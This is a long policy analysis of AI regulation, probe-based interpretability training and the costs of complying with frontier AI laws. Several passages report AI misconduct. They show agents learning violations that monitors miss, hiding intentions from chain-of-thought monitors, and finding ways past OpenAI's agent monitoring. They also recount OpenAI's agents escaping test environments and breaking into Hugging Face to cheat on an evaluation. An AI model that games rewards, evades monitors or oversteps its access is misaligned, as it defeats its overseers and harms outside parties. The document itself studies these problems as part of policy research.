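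Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that the incentives under any imperfect monitor encourage this problem. Suppose an agent earns 10 for completing a task and loses 15 if a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Obeying the rule gives it a 40% chance of success and average earnings of 4, while breaking the rule raises the chance to 90% and the average to 9, minus the expected penalty.

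| Share of violations the monitor catches | Average reward for breaking the rule | Average reward for obeying |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 4 |
| 33% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 7.5 | 4 |

A monitor that catches half of the violations is good enough at first. But if the agent happens to try a kind of violation that the monitor catches only one time in ten, training will reinforce that behavior. More training can then make the agent less safe, and a better monitor helps only until the agent finds another kind of violation that the monitor usually misses.

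*CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, reports a similar result from rewarding agents partly on the verdict of a monitor that read their written reasoning. Light pressure from the monitor made the agents more capable and better behaved, but under too much pressure they kept cheating at a significant rate and hid their intentions. Since it's hard to tell when reasoning has become misleading, the paper suggests that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", giving up the improvement to keep the reasoning readable.

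Such training could mislead an inspector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model takes shortcuts in 40 of every 100 tasks and mentions 30 of them in its reasoning. After training with a penalty on the reasoning, it takes 38 shortcuts and mentions only 10. Shortcuts have fallen by only 5%, and hidden ones have risen from 10 to 28, but an inspector who judged the model by its reasoning would report that shortcuts had fallen by two-thirds.

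Not every reward has this effect. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* proposes that the danger comes from rewards that conflict with clear reasoning. In a task where a model has to track coin flips, for instance, a length penalty forces it to use abbreviations that an observer can't interpret. A penalty on mentioning shortcuts would also conflict with clear reasoning, because a model could still benefit from taking a shortcut and avoid the penalty by not mentioning it.

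OpenAI's results concern written reasoning, and nobody knows how far they apply to activations. This uncertainty is the DeepMind researcher's main argument for studying the question. The essay argues that all training optimizes an imperfect proxy for what developers want, and that only experiments can show which proxies remain reliable when optimized. A model also tends to learn whatever is easiest, so if it has an acceptable way to earn the reward, a probe only has to be harder to fool than the desired behaviour is to learn.

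The hallucination experiment partly supports this. The probes still worked on the model's activations after training, and Prasad and colleagues conclude that it was easier for Gemma to learn to correct itself than to evade them. They add that this might change with more training. Hallucination is also a mild test, since a model usually gains nothing by hiding an honest mistake. A model that got more reward by deceiving its users would have a much stronger incentive to evade the probe.

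The details of the training probably matter too. The DeepMind researcher is more worried about retraining the probe about every hundred steps than about keeping it fixed, because the model might then learn to be unreadable by any probe. If the probe stays fixed, engineers can probably train a new one afterwards that works. Developers have long used *reward models*, which predict how people would rate an answer, without any known harm to interpretability. These often work much like a probe on the model's last layer. One critic replies that learning from a probe's score could be worse than adjusting the weights directly against it, because the model may learn tricks that work on other probes too.

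The essay also speculates that using a model's internals purely to improve capability would do less damage than using them for safety. Training a model not to cheat might create an incentive to disguise deception, but training it to write tidier code would not. If so, the capability gains that seem least related to safety could also harm it the least.

As a compromise, Goodfire proposes training with one set of interpretability tools and inspecting with another. Training tools must use little compute because they run constantly, while an inspection before release can be slow and thorough. Goodfire admits that this protection has limits, because many interpretability tools rely on the same assumptions about how models represent ideas. A model that learned to violate one of those assumptions might evade both sets of tools.

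The sharpest remaining disagreement is about who should bear the burden of proof. The DeepMind researcher points out that interpretability hasn't yet proved reliable as a safety check ("We don't have lie detectors that I trust"), so banning promising research to protect it would be premature. A critic answers that developers will adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it does harm. The critic's concern is reasonable for frontier training, where a mistake could undermine the only tools that might reveal it. It is a weaker argument against experiments on small models like Gemma, which are how researchers would learn whether a method does harm.

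### How much of this any law caused

None of the laws requires interpretability work, and they can't have prompted H3 or Mamba, which came before all of them. Goodfire's researchers say they did their later work because checking facts is expensive, models may recite private or copyrighted text, and faults in training are hard to find. Ai2 publishes its data voluntarily.

Accidents and commercial interest seem to have driven more investment in interpretability than laws have. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with the startup, Goodfire, several times in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's staff were then trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company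 Hugging Face to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. A developer in that position would want to know what had happened inside its models even if no regulator asked, so laws have probably caused almost no additional investment here.

The European Code could change that by making the first step easier. A developer that builds a secure system for outside evaluators to read activations has also built part of what its own engineers would need to train with probes. In the sunk-cost model, the probe is the tool that becomes worth adopting once the system exists. How much this adds depends on how hard the system is to build, which people with relevant experience disagree about. The DeepMind researcher expects the work to be troublesome enough that a developer would want a large gain in return, while one critic thinks it would take a few days. If the critic is right, a mandate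 would add little, because developers could already build the system easily.

A regulator might also limit capability gains. If inspectors came to depend on probes, they would have good reason to forbid developers from training on those probes, and developers would miss out on any capability that training could have brought.

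## Estimates of compliance cost and of who bears it

Published estimates of the cost of complying with AI laws range from less than 0.1% of a model's budget to 17%. Much of that gap comes from choices about which costs to count and what to compare them with.

### From 0.07% to 17%

The lowest figures come from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo by a non-profit that was arguing for strict European rules on general-purpose models. It estimates the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft of June 2023, the toughest text then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, the memo assumes that five extra people spend three months on evaluations. Three are operations and legal staff paid €200,000 a year each, and two are specialist testers paid about €425,000 each, so three months' pay for all five comes to roughly €362,500. An outside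 evaluation adds about €101,000. Documentation and a *quality management system*, the internal procedures a firm uses to make sure it follows the rules, add a flat €360,000.

In the memo's estimates, the internal evaluation takes a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute, and the outside evaluation costs more for larger models.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share |
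|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

From the first row to the last, investment grows 33-fold but the cost of compliance grows by only about 70%, so most of that cost is close to fixed.

The percentages also depend on the memo's denominator, which includes the full purchase price of the chips and other hardware on the grounds that developers often have to buy their own. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, note that 10^26 operations corresponded to about $100 million in training costs in 2023. As a share of that amount, the same compliance work would come to roughly 1.5% rather than 0.07%.

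The 17% comes from a 2021 study that Andrea Renda of CEPS, a Brussels think tank, led for the European Commission. The researchers took a typical AI system that costs €170,000 to develop and added up the costs of meeting the main requirements for high-risk systems, such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. They arrived at about €29,000, or 17%.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, then applied the 17% to the whole industry and calculated that the Act would cut European investment in AI by almost a fifth. Renda and two colleagues replied that the figure applies only to a firm that sells a high-risk system and doesn't already do any of what the Act requires. A firm that already keeps good records and tests its software would pay less. The figure also doesn't cover frontier developers' general-purpose models, because the 2021 proposal had no rules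 for them. The Commission estimated in its proposal that compliance for the same €170,000 system would cost €6,000 to €7,000, about 4%, though it counted the yearly cost of human oversight separately.

The 17% also excludes the quality management system, which The Future Society estimates would cost about €330,000, using the Commission's impact assessment. If the company that ranks job applicants had no such system in place and sold one AI system that cost €170,000 to build, it would pay about €359,000 to comply, more than twice the build cost. A company with 20 such AI systems could use one set of procedures for all of them and would pay about €46,000 for each, or 27% of the build cost. The final Act allows very small firms a simplified version of the quality management system.

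### Asking language models for the hours

The best-known figures for New York's RAISE Act are in hours and come from Rinehart (2025), *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*. Rinehart asked leading language models to read the bill and estimate how long a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Rinehart wrote for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours lighter regulation. The bill at that time still required regular outside audits, but the law that takes effect in January 2027 doesn't, so the estimates cover a somewhat different set of duties.

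Rinehart had tried the method a few months earlier in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), where he told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and compared their answers with official estimates for three other rules.

| Rule | Official hours per company, first year | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, privacy risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
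| California, automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Proposed federal reporting rule for advanced AI | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

Rinehart concludes that officials may be too optimistic, but accepts that the models' answers are not definitive. The comparison doesn't really support even this cautious conclusion, because it sets one kind of guess against another, and nobody has checked either against the hours companies spent. Any agreement between Claude and Grok may come from training on the same complaints about red tape.

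The official estimates aren't much more reliable. The Commerce Department estimated that the federal reporting rule would take 5,000 hours a year in total for no more than 15 companies, which Rinehart converted to 333 hours per company. He also cites a GAO review of 200 official paperwork estimates, which found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

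### What 2,810 hours would cost

At an assumed $200 an hour, 2,810 hours cost $562,000. That is 0.11% of annual revenue for a developer that has just reached the $500 million revenue threshold, and about 0.003% of the $17 billion in revenue that Anthropic reported for the third quarter of 2026.

The hourly rate is as uncertain as the number of hours. For risk assessments, California's economists used $56.40 an hour, a blended rate for office staff, compliance officers and lawyers. Rinehart found market rates of $148 for cybersecurity consultants and $395 for some software engineers. The total cost is about $60,000 with the fewest hours and lowest rate, and $1.1 million with the most hours and highest rate. Even the higher figure is only 0.22% of revenue for the smallest developer subject to all the requirements.

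The estimates mostly cover staff time spent on writing, testing and filing. That time alone would probably not slow developers down much, but the estimates may leave out larger costs.

A count of compliance hours leaves out the cost of computing power for safety tests. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion a year on computing power and uses 1% of it for safety tests that it would not otherwise have run. Those tests cost $50 million, about 89 times as much as the 2,810 hours. The count also leaves out security costs. A developer that promises in its framework to protect its model weights against a foreign intelligence service may have to rebuild parts of its data centres.

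Delay could cost still more. Revenue of $17 billion a quarter is about $185 million a day. If a new model would raise that by 5%, each day's delay would cost about $9 million in sales, or 16 times the $562,000. This is closer to an upper limit, because some of those sales would be delayed rather than lost, and testing can overlap with other release preparations. Still, the cost of preparing a document can be a poor measure of what it costs to wait for it. O'Keefe and Frazier cite American environmental impact statements, which cost between $250,000 and $2 million but took 1,675 days on average.

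Experience with the brokers suggests the same. The SEC's cost forecast for their controls rule left out new software, and carrying brokers' IT budgets then rose by 24%.

The effect on capability also depends on who does the work. A lawyer who writes a transparency report would not otherwise have improved the model, but an engineer who leaves the training team for three months might have made training 1% more efficient, which would be worth another $50 million a year to the developer with the $5 billion computing budget. An estimate in dollars per hour captures little of this difference.

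### The share of the work that is new

Every estimate also depends on an assumption about how much of the required work developers would have done anyway. The Future Society assumes that the five people in its estimate are added to companies' existing testing teams, and it leaves out work such as training models to avoid harmful speech. The CEPS figure of 17% is for a firm that starts out doing none of the required work. The spillover also depends on how much additional investment the requirements cause.

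Suppose the required work costs R, a share a of it is additional, and each dollar of additional work brings the developer s dollars' worth of capability. Then

cost = a × R

spillover = s × a × R

net effect = (s − 1) × a × R

If R is $562,000, s is 0.5 and only a tenth of the work is new (a = 0.1), the law costs the developer $56,200 and returns $28,100. If all of the work is new (a = 1), it costs $562,000 and returns $281,000. Whether the developer gains or loses overall depends only on s, but the gain or loss is small when a is small.

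Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, argued that it would require few changes from what most AI companies already do. If he was right, complying with the law costs little, but developers also can't learn much from it. Defenders of a law therefore can't claim both that it is nearly free and that it will make developers better at their work. Critics can consistently call a law both expensive and useless to developers, although a law that requires a lot of new work leaves more room for a spillover into capabilities.

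The formula is too simple because the safety work that a law adds may have a lower s than safety work in general. This will be true if Trout is right that developers neglect the safety work that benefits them least. A study that credited the benefits of all of a developer's testing to a law that caused only the last tenth would then exaggerate the spillover in two ways. It would count testing that the developer would have done anyway, and it would assume that the added testing was as beneficial as the rest.

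### Do these rules favour large firms?

By The Future Society's figures, compliance costs are about 19 times as large a share of investment for the smallest model as for the largest. A law that applied to every developer would therefore help the biggest ones relative to the rest. The brokers' rule had a similar effect, as did the GDPR among website suppliers for at least a week.

Revenue thresholds change who bears the cost. California's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) records that legislators raised the threshold in SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million to answer the bill's opponents, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. For a firm with $100 million in revenue, the $562,000 would have been 0.56% of revenue. A firm of that size is now exempt from most of the duties, while its larger rivals pay. The burden is heaviest for a firm just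 above the threshold, but even there the known costs are small.

Computing power keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold in training compute that once covered only the richest companies in the industry can come to cover much smaller ones. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million in 2023, then 10^25 cost about $10 million. If the price halves every two years, 10^25 operations would cost $2.5 million in 2027 and about $600,000 in 2031, which many start-ups could afford, including firms with a few dozen employees.

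In December 2023, The Future Society could name only OpenAI and, tentatively, Inflection as companies with a model above 10^25 FLOPs. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts today's leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times that threshold. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a safeguard against this growth in compute, since it initially covered only models that passed 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million to train.

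### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 this problem became part of a dispute over a federal bill. On 16 October, *Politico* published a draft that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's main terms. Independent evaluators would check developers' models, the Commerce Department could ask a court to block a model in narrow cases, and the bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

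David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected to the threshold of 10^25 operations. In a post quoted in part by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes reports that he raised the point again on 30 November and added that well-funded laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than their smaller competitors.

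The strongest reply is in the proposal behind the draft. In June, Anthropic (2026) recommended covering only developers that pass 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* sets out the same scope. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, describing the draft as a translation of those ideas into legislative language.

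If the draft kept both conditions, a start-up that crossed the compute threshold would have no obligations until its revenue also passed $500 million. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up reaching that revenue. WIRED replied that a handful of promising ones arguably could. This gives some support to Sacks's "eventually", as does the fact that a fixed dollar threshold covers more firms as an industry grows. A start-up that earned $30 million and doubled its revenue every year would pass $500 million in just over four years. By then, a cost of $562,000 would be about 0.1% of its annual revenue and would hardly threaten its survival.

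Sacks's objection fits existing European law better, since the EU's line of 10^25 has no revenue condition.

Raising the compute threshold could miss some powerful models, since developers find ways to get more out of the same computing power. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it worried that even a threshold of 10^26 operations might do this. Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, gave a revenue cutoff of around $100 million as an example and recommended reviewing such thresholds periodically. The company has since become more lenient toward mid-sized firms.

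Another option is to drop the model-based test and regulate companies by their total annual spending on AI research or computing power, as in a proposal published by Carnegie Endowment (2025). This would exempt the start-up that trains a 10^25 FLOP model for $600,000 in 2031. It would also exempt a small company that found a cheap way to build something dangerous, which is presumably why Anthropic's framework suggests that a capability-based threshold may eventually make sense.

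Safety advocates criticized the draft as too weak, and one of their complaints concerns cost. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that evaluators could certify themselves, without any licence or official standard. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Small developers would welcome the low price. But an audit that requires nothing new is cheap because it leads to almost no additional investment, which also makes it useless for safety and as a source of spillovers.

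Overriding state laws would also save developers some compliance costs. California, New York and Illinois require similar frameworks and reports, so a single national rule would probably remove more duplicate filing than duplicate testing. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part of the draft that would override state laws.

### French firms with 49 employees

Thresholds protect small firms but can discourage them from growing. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied this in France, where a bundle of labour regulations applies once a firm has 50 employees. The share of firms that innovate normally rises with size, but they found that it falls sharply just below 50 employees. Firms in that range also responded much less than others when foreign demand for their products increased.

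The likely reason is that a successful invention makes a firm grow. For a firm with 48 employees, that growth would trigger the new obligations, which makes the invention less valuable. A firm with 20 employees can grow much more before the obligations apply, and one with 200 already complies. Firms with a big idea also seem to ignore the threshold, since they expect to grow far beyond it. The missing inventions would mostly have been minor improvements.

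Aghion and colleagues then fitted an economic model to the data. In it, the regulations work like a tax of about 2.5% on profits and reduce innovation across the French economy by about 5.4%. About four-fifths of the loss to the economy came from firms innovating less, and the rest from changes in which firms existed and how large they were.

Judging by the known costs, an AI developer near $500 million in revenue has less reason than the French firms to limit its growth. If it keeps a fifth of its revenue as profit, the known cost of $562,000 is 0.56% of that profit, less than a quarter of the French burden. But if computing power, security and delays made the true cost ten times as large, it would be 5.6% of profit, more than twice the French burden. How seriously AI developers should take the French result therefore depends on the omitted costs.

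The kind of threshold also matters. A French firm can hardly expand without hiring, whereas a developer that wants to stay below 10^26 operations can look for ways to train a better model with less computing power. Some developers might find them, and their capability gain would then come from avoiding a safety law rather than obeying it. But a developer could profit from more efficient training without any law, so it is unlikely to have neglected many ways to improve efficiency.

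### Software that does the compliance work

Automation may reduce the cost of the hours spent on compliance. O'Keefe and Frazier use the term *automated compliance* for the prospect that AI systems will do many compliance tasks cheaply and on their own. They expect AI agents to attack other models in search of flaws, run safety tests, file transparency reports, track changes in the law and correspond with regulators. Guarding a data centre would still take people. The legal scholar Paul Ohm thinks automation could bring the cost of compliance close to zero. O'Keefe and Frazier, who say they are generally on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation, both expect more of the cost to remain.

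If software took over 80% of the 2,810 hours at a cost of $5 per hour replaced, the bill would drop from $562,000 to about $124,000. This would help small firms most, because it shrinks the fixed part of the cost. It would not reduce release delays, and it might increase the computing power used for tests, since software can always run more attack prompts.

Automation could also change the spillover. A system that finds flaws in a developer's models can give the developer's training team examples to fix, and the developer might sell the system to other firms. But if an AI agent reads the logs and writes the report, engineers may never notice the mislabelled applicants.

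O'Keefe and Frazier propose an *automatability trigger*, under which a rule would take effect only once AI tools could do enough of the work to bring compliance costs below a set level. This would spare small developers the expensive early years, but a dangerous model might arrive before cheap compliance software did. Somebody would also have to certify that the cost had fallen far enough. For the proposed federal reporting rule, the language models' estimates of first-year work ran from 280 to 1,140 hours, so whether a trigger set at 500 hours had been met would depend on which model's estimate the regulator used.

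## What AI developers did under the first frontier laws

Developers of the largest general-purpose models have had binding safety duties in Europe since August 2025 and in California since January 2026. Their conduct since then is the most direct evidence of how frontier developers respond to such laws, but it shows little about whether compliance makes them more capable. This is partly because the laws mostly required what the leading developers had already promised to do, and partly because an accident in July 2026 seems to have changed behaviour more than any law did.

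### What developers had already promised

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies that twelve companies had published by December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. The first of these policies dates from September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve such policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

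| Practice | Company policies in late 2025 | What the laws add |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights from theft | In 11 of 12 policies | Penalties for breaking the promise |
| Setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities | In 9 of 12 policies, often in vague terms | Under the Code of Practice, measurable thresholds, including one the model has not reached |
| Internal audit of risk management | 7 of 12 companies scored zero | In Illinois, a yearly outside audit that covers internal controls, from 2028 |

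SB 53 added little on weight security, at least on paper. But the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study which found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly and had shown the least commitment to securing model weights. If companies were promising this protection without providing it, a binding promise could lead to real additional investment. (Companies also have good reasons not to describe their defences, so outsiders may underrate them.)

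The Code's measurable thresholds are newer. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often defined unacceptable risk with words like "severe" and gave no condition that anyone could check. A developer has to test its model to show that it is below a measurable threshold, so this part of the Code probably leads to more testing than the companies' older policies did.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. The median was 55 points below this best practice for governance, which covers matters such as risk officers, auditors and boards, but 22 points below it for analysing and evaluating risks. Companies that catch up with their rivals would therefore probably add mainly managers and procedures, which a training team can't use, rather than tests, which it could.

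Both comparisons cover what companies wrote, not what they did. They also don't clearly show what companies wrote before regulation. The European duties had already applied for four months, California had passed SB 53 in September, and companies had announced over half of their frameworks during 2025. Some companies may have written theirs because they expected the laws, in which case part of the baseline was itself additional investment. But the promise companies made in Seoul is at least as good an explanation, since it was due in February 2025.

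### How the frameworks changed

A developer's obligations under SB 53 depend largely on its own framework, so the developer can reduce them by rewriting it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, commitment by commitment. Of the existing commitments that changed, three-quarters were weakened, removed or moved to another document. The developers also added 173 commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision, so weakened, removed and moved commitments together make up slightly less than half of all changes.

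Zhu then checked whether a reader would learn from the developer's own account of a revision that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. For 64% of changes, the reader would not. Developers hinted at about half of these changes, for example by remarking that procedural commitments had changed, and did not mention the other half. Readers were also less likely to learn of a weakened commitment than a strengthened one.

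SB 53 made no visible difference to how developers changed their commitments or disclosed those changes. Developers didn't properly disclose 60% of changes in revisions before 1 January 2026 and 67% in later ones. Of the commitments that changed, 78% became weaker before that date and 72% after. With only eight revisions to compare, neither difference means much. Still, if binding promises had led developers to promise less, the share that became weaker should have risen, and it didn't. But developers may have weakened their commitments in advance, because they knew from September 2025 that the law was coming.

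One reason for the lack of improvement is that the law requires developers to justify a material modification, but not to list what changed. Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy of most revisions to its main policy, but not of the largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0. That revision changed 86 commitments, and Anthropic's account of it omitted 27 of the changes. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, including one in June 2026 that changed 44 commitments. It isn't clear whether this broke the law, because SB 53 doesn't define a material modification.

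Anthropic also has a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which now contains the security-audit commitments that the company dropped from its main policy in version 3.0. Anthropic lists the changes between four versions of this document from December 2025 to July 2026, but it has withdrawn the first three, so outsiders can't check the list. If developers handle legal compliance in a separate document, and perhaps with a separate team, their engineers may have less reason to use what the compliance staff learn.

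An important limitation of Zhu's findings is that AI models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently. Other models' coding closely matched Zhu's on whether commitments had become weaker, but matched less well on whether the developer had announced the change, so the finding about weakening is firmer. Weaker wording doesn't prove weaker safety work, but it does mean that the law can compel less of that work, so less of any resulting spillover would count as an effect of the law.

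### A hack that fell outside the law

In the most serious known failure since SB 53 took effect, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI has stated that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon afterwards.

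*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of these incidents triggered California's reporting rules. The law was written for catastrophes and did not clearly cover a break-in that injured nobody. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) confirms that the state considered the attack below the law's threshold. OpenAI made the attack public itself.

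Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena. Bonta sued in mid-November, alleging that the company had tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also alleges deceptive claims about safety. The complaint's caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. If the suit succeeds, developers may invest more in monitoring because of laws that apply to every business, which would make the effect of SB 53 even harder to isolate.

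Developers' conduct in Europe is less visible. Those that sign the Code of Practice send their updated frameworks and incident reports to the AI Office, which could not enforce these duties until August 2026. The AI Office receives each updated framework within five business days, so it could use Zhu's method to check every signatory's revisions. Outsiders can use the method only on documents that developers publish.

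The attack also casts doubt on the comparison between frontier developers and the well-equipped brokers. A developer can track its experiments without monitoring what agents do during them. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes a three-week test by a researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI. They found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. When the test began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all.

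OpenAI has since closed that gap for its strongest models. According to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This is the clearest example of a frontier developer building a system that might produce a spillover, because a monitor that catches an agent cheating can also reveal a badly designed training task. OpenAI has not published an estimate of any such gain, and the investment followed an accident rather than a legal requirement.

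### Why OpenAI asked for a stricter law

On 21 August 2026, a month after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents and maintain stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law.

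Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes OpenAI as saying alongside the request that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and needed substantial engineering work and computing power. The company had also paused some internal work on Astra until it could put stronger security controls in place. OpenAI, the developer with the most recent experience of building such safeguards, was therefore describing a net negative effect on capability, at least in the short run. It had some reason to emphasise these burdens, since the public was then asking how seriously it took safety. But if the safeguards had made its work much more efficient, it would have had an even better reason to say so when asking its rivals to do the same work.

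People who suspect a commercial motive point out that large companies can absorb these costs more easily than their competitors. An expert in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article thinks OpenAI may want both to prevent a catastrophe and to preserve its lead. The cost argument is weak if the competitors are start-ups, because SB 53's revenue threshold exempts them from most of its duties. It is stronger for large rivals that have not yet built their own monitoring.

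Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitoring delays each new OpenAI model by four weeks. OpenAI then falls four weeks behind developers that skip monitoring, but a law requiring it of everyone would remove that disadvantage by delaying them all equally. A rival that still has to build a monitoring system might lose another eight weeks, which would give OpenAI a temporary lead. OpenAI would therefore have both a commercial reason and a safety reason to want the amendment, whichever one motivated it.

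OpenAI's earlier lobbying fits the commercial reading a little better. In June it had proposed writing the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then overriding state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). If Congress adopted that plan, a change to California's law might become part of the federal law, and OpenAI would face a single set of rules that matched what it had already built.

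The wording also protects OpenAI more than the general request suggests. The monitoring duty would cover conduct that could both get past another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. California alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI's agents had escaped their testing environment and were misusing other people's resources. An agent that used someone else's computers without touching confidential data might fall outside the proposed duty, even though that misuse could be the best early warning of a worse incident.

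The most plausible commercial motive is to avoid falling behind rivals, and there is little wrong with that. A developer that pays for safety work has good reason to want its rivals to pay for it too. Legislators can use that interest as long as they write the definitions themselves.

### Did compliance speed anyone up?

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, which had access to internal data, attributes most of the acceleration to AI helping with Anthropic's research. SB 53 and most of Europe's first year of duties fall within the faster period, so the dates alone could easily suggest that compliance made developers more capable.

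Compliance may have contributed to the speedup METR estimated, but a small contribution wouldn't be visible in that estimate. If better logs and tests made Anthropic's research 2% faster, that would be only a fiftieth of the increase from a doubling, far too little to show up in an estimate of "about twice". To measure it, researchers would need a similar developer with the same AI assistance and computing power but no legal duties, and there isn't one.

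Google DeepMind, which has the same duties, is the closest comparison. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI was writing most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

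If the laws had caused the doubling at Anthropic, something similar should have happened at Google DeepMind, so a large effect of compliance is unlikely. But the two companies used different measures and may have invested very different amounts in compliance, so the comparison can't rule out a small gain or loss at either. Google DeepMind's account has also become less clear. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

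Safety policies may still indirectly help developers automate research. Six of the twelve policies in METR's comparison, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, treat AI's ability to do AI research as a possible danger. To find out whether a model has reached a dangerous level, a developer has to test how well it performs research tasks, and the results would also help a manager decide whether to give it more of them. The duty to assess risks from internal use could also prompt such tests. They probably have more commercial value than tests of weapons knowledge, though a developer that depends on AI for its research would want them even if no law required them.

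The same thresholds also show how hard it can be to hold a developer to a prediction about acceleration. Google DeepMind's framework once described the dangerous level as progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, such as a doubling. Zhu found that a later version omits the number and compares progress only with "historical rates", although the company announced that it had sharpened its capability levels. An inspector at a company accelerating as Anthropic is would have had a figure to check under the old wording.

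Developers' own reports may not show whether compliance made them more capable either. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report concluded that the report had understated the company's acceleration. If a company can underestimate a doubling of its pace, its managers are unlikely to know what share of a much smaller change came from compliance.

### What rivals could learn

Anthropic redacted most of the safety evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. This suggests another kind of spillover, in which a company's safety work benefits its competitors.

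To find out whether AI is speeding up a company's research, an evaluator has to look at which tasks the company gives its models and how much faster those tasks become. If an unredacted report revealed that agents had tripled the speed of one kind of experiment but not sped up another, a rival could assign its own agents accordingly and skip months of trial and error.

Anthropic's explanation is credible, but outsiders can't check it, and the company was preparing to go public, which gave it other reasons to guard its methods. Redacting evidence to prevent copying also prevents readers from using it to judge METR's conclusion, which is a drawback for safety.

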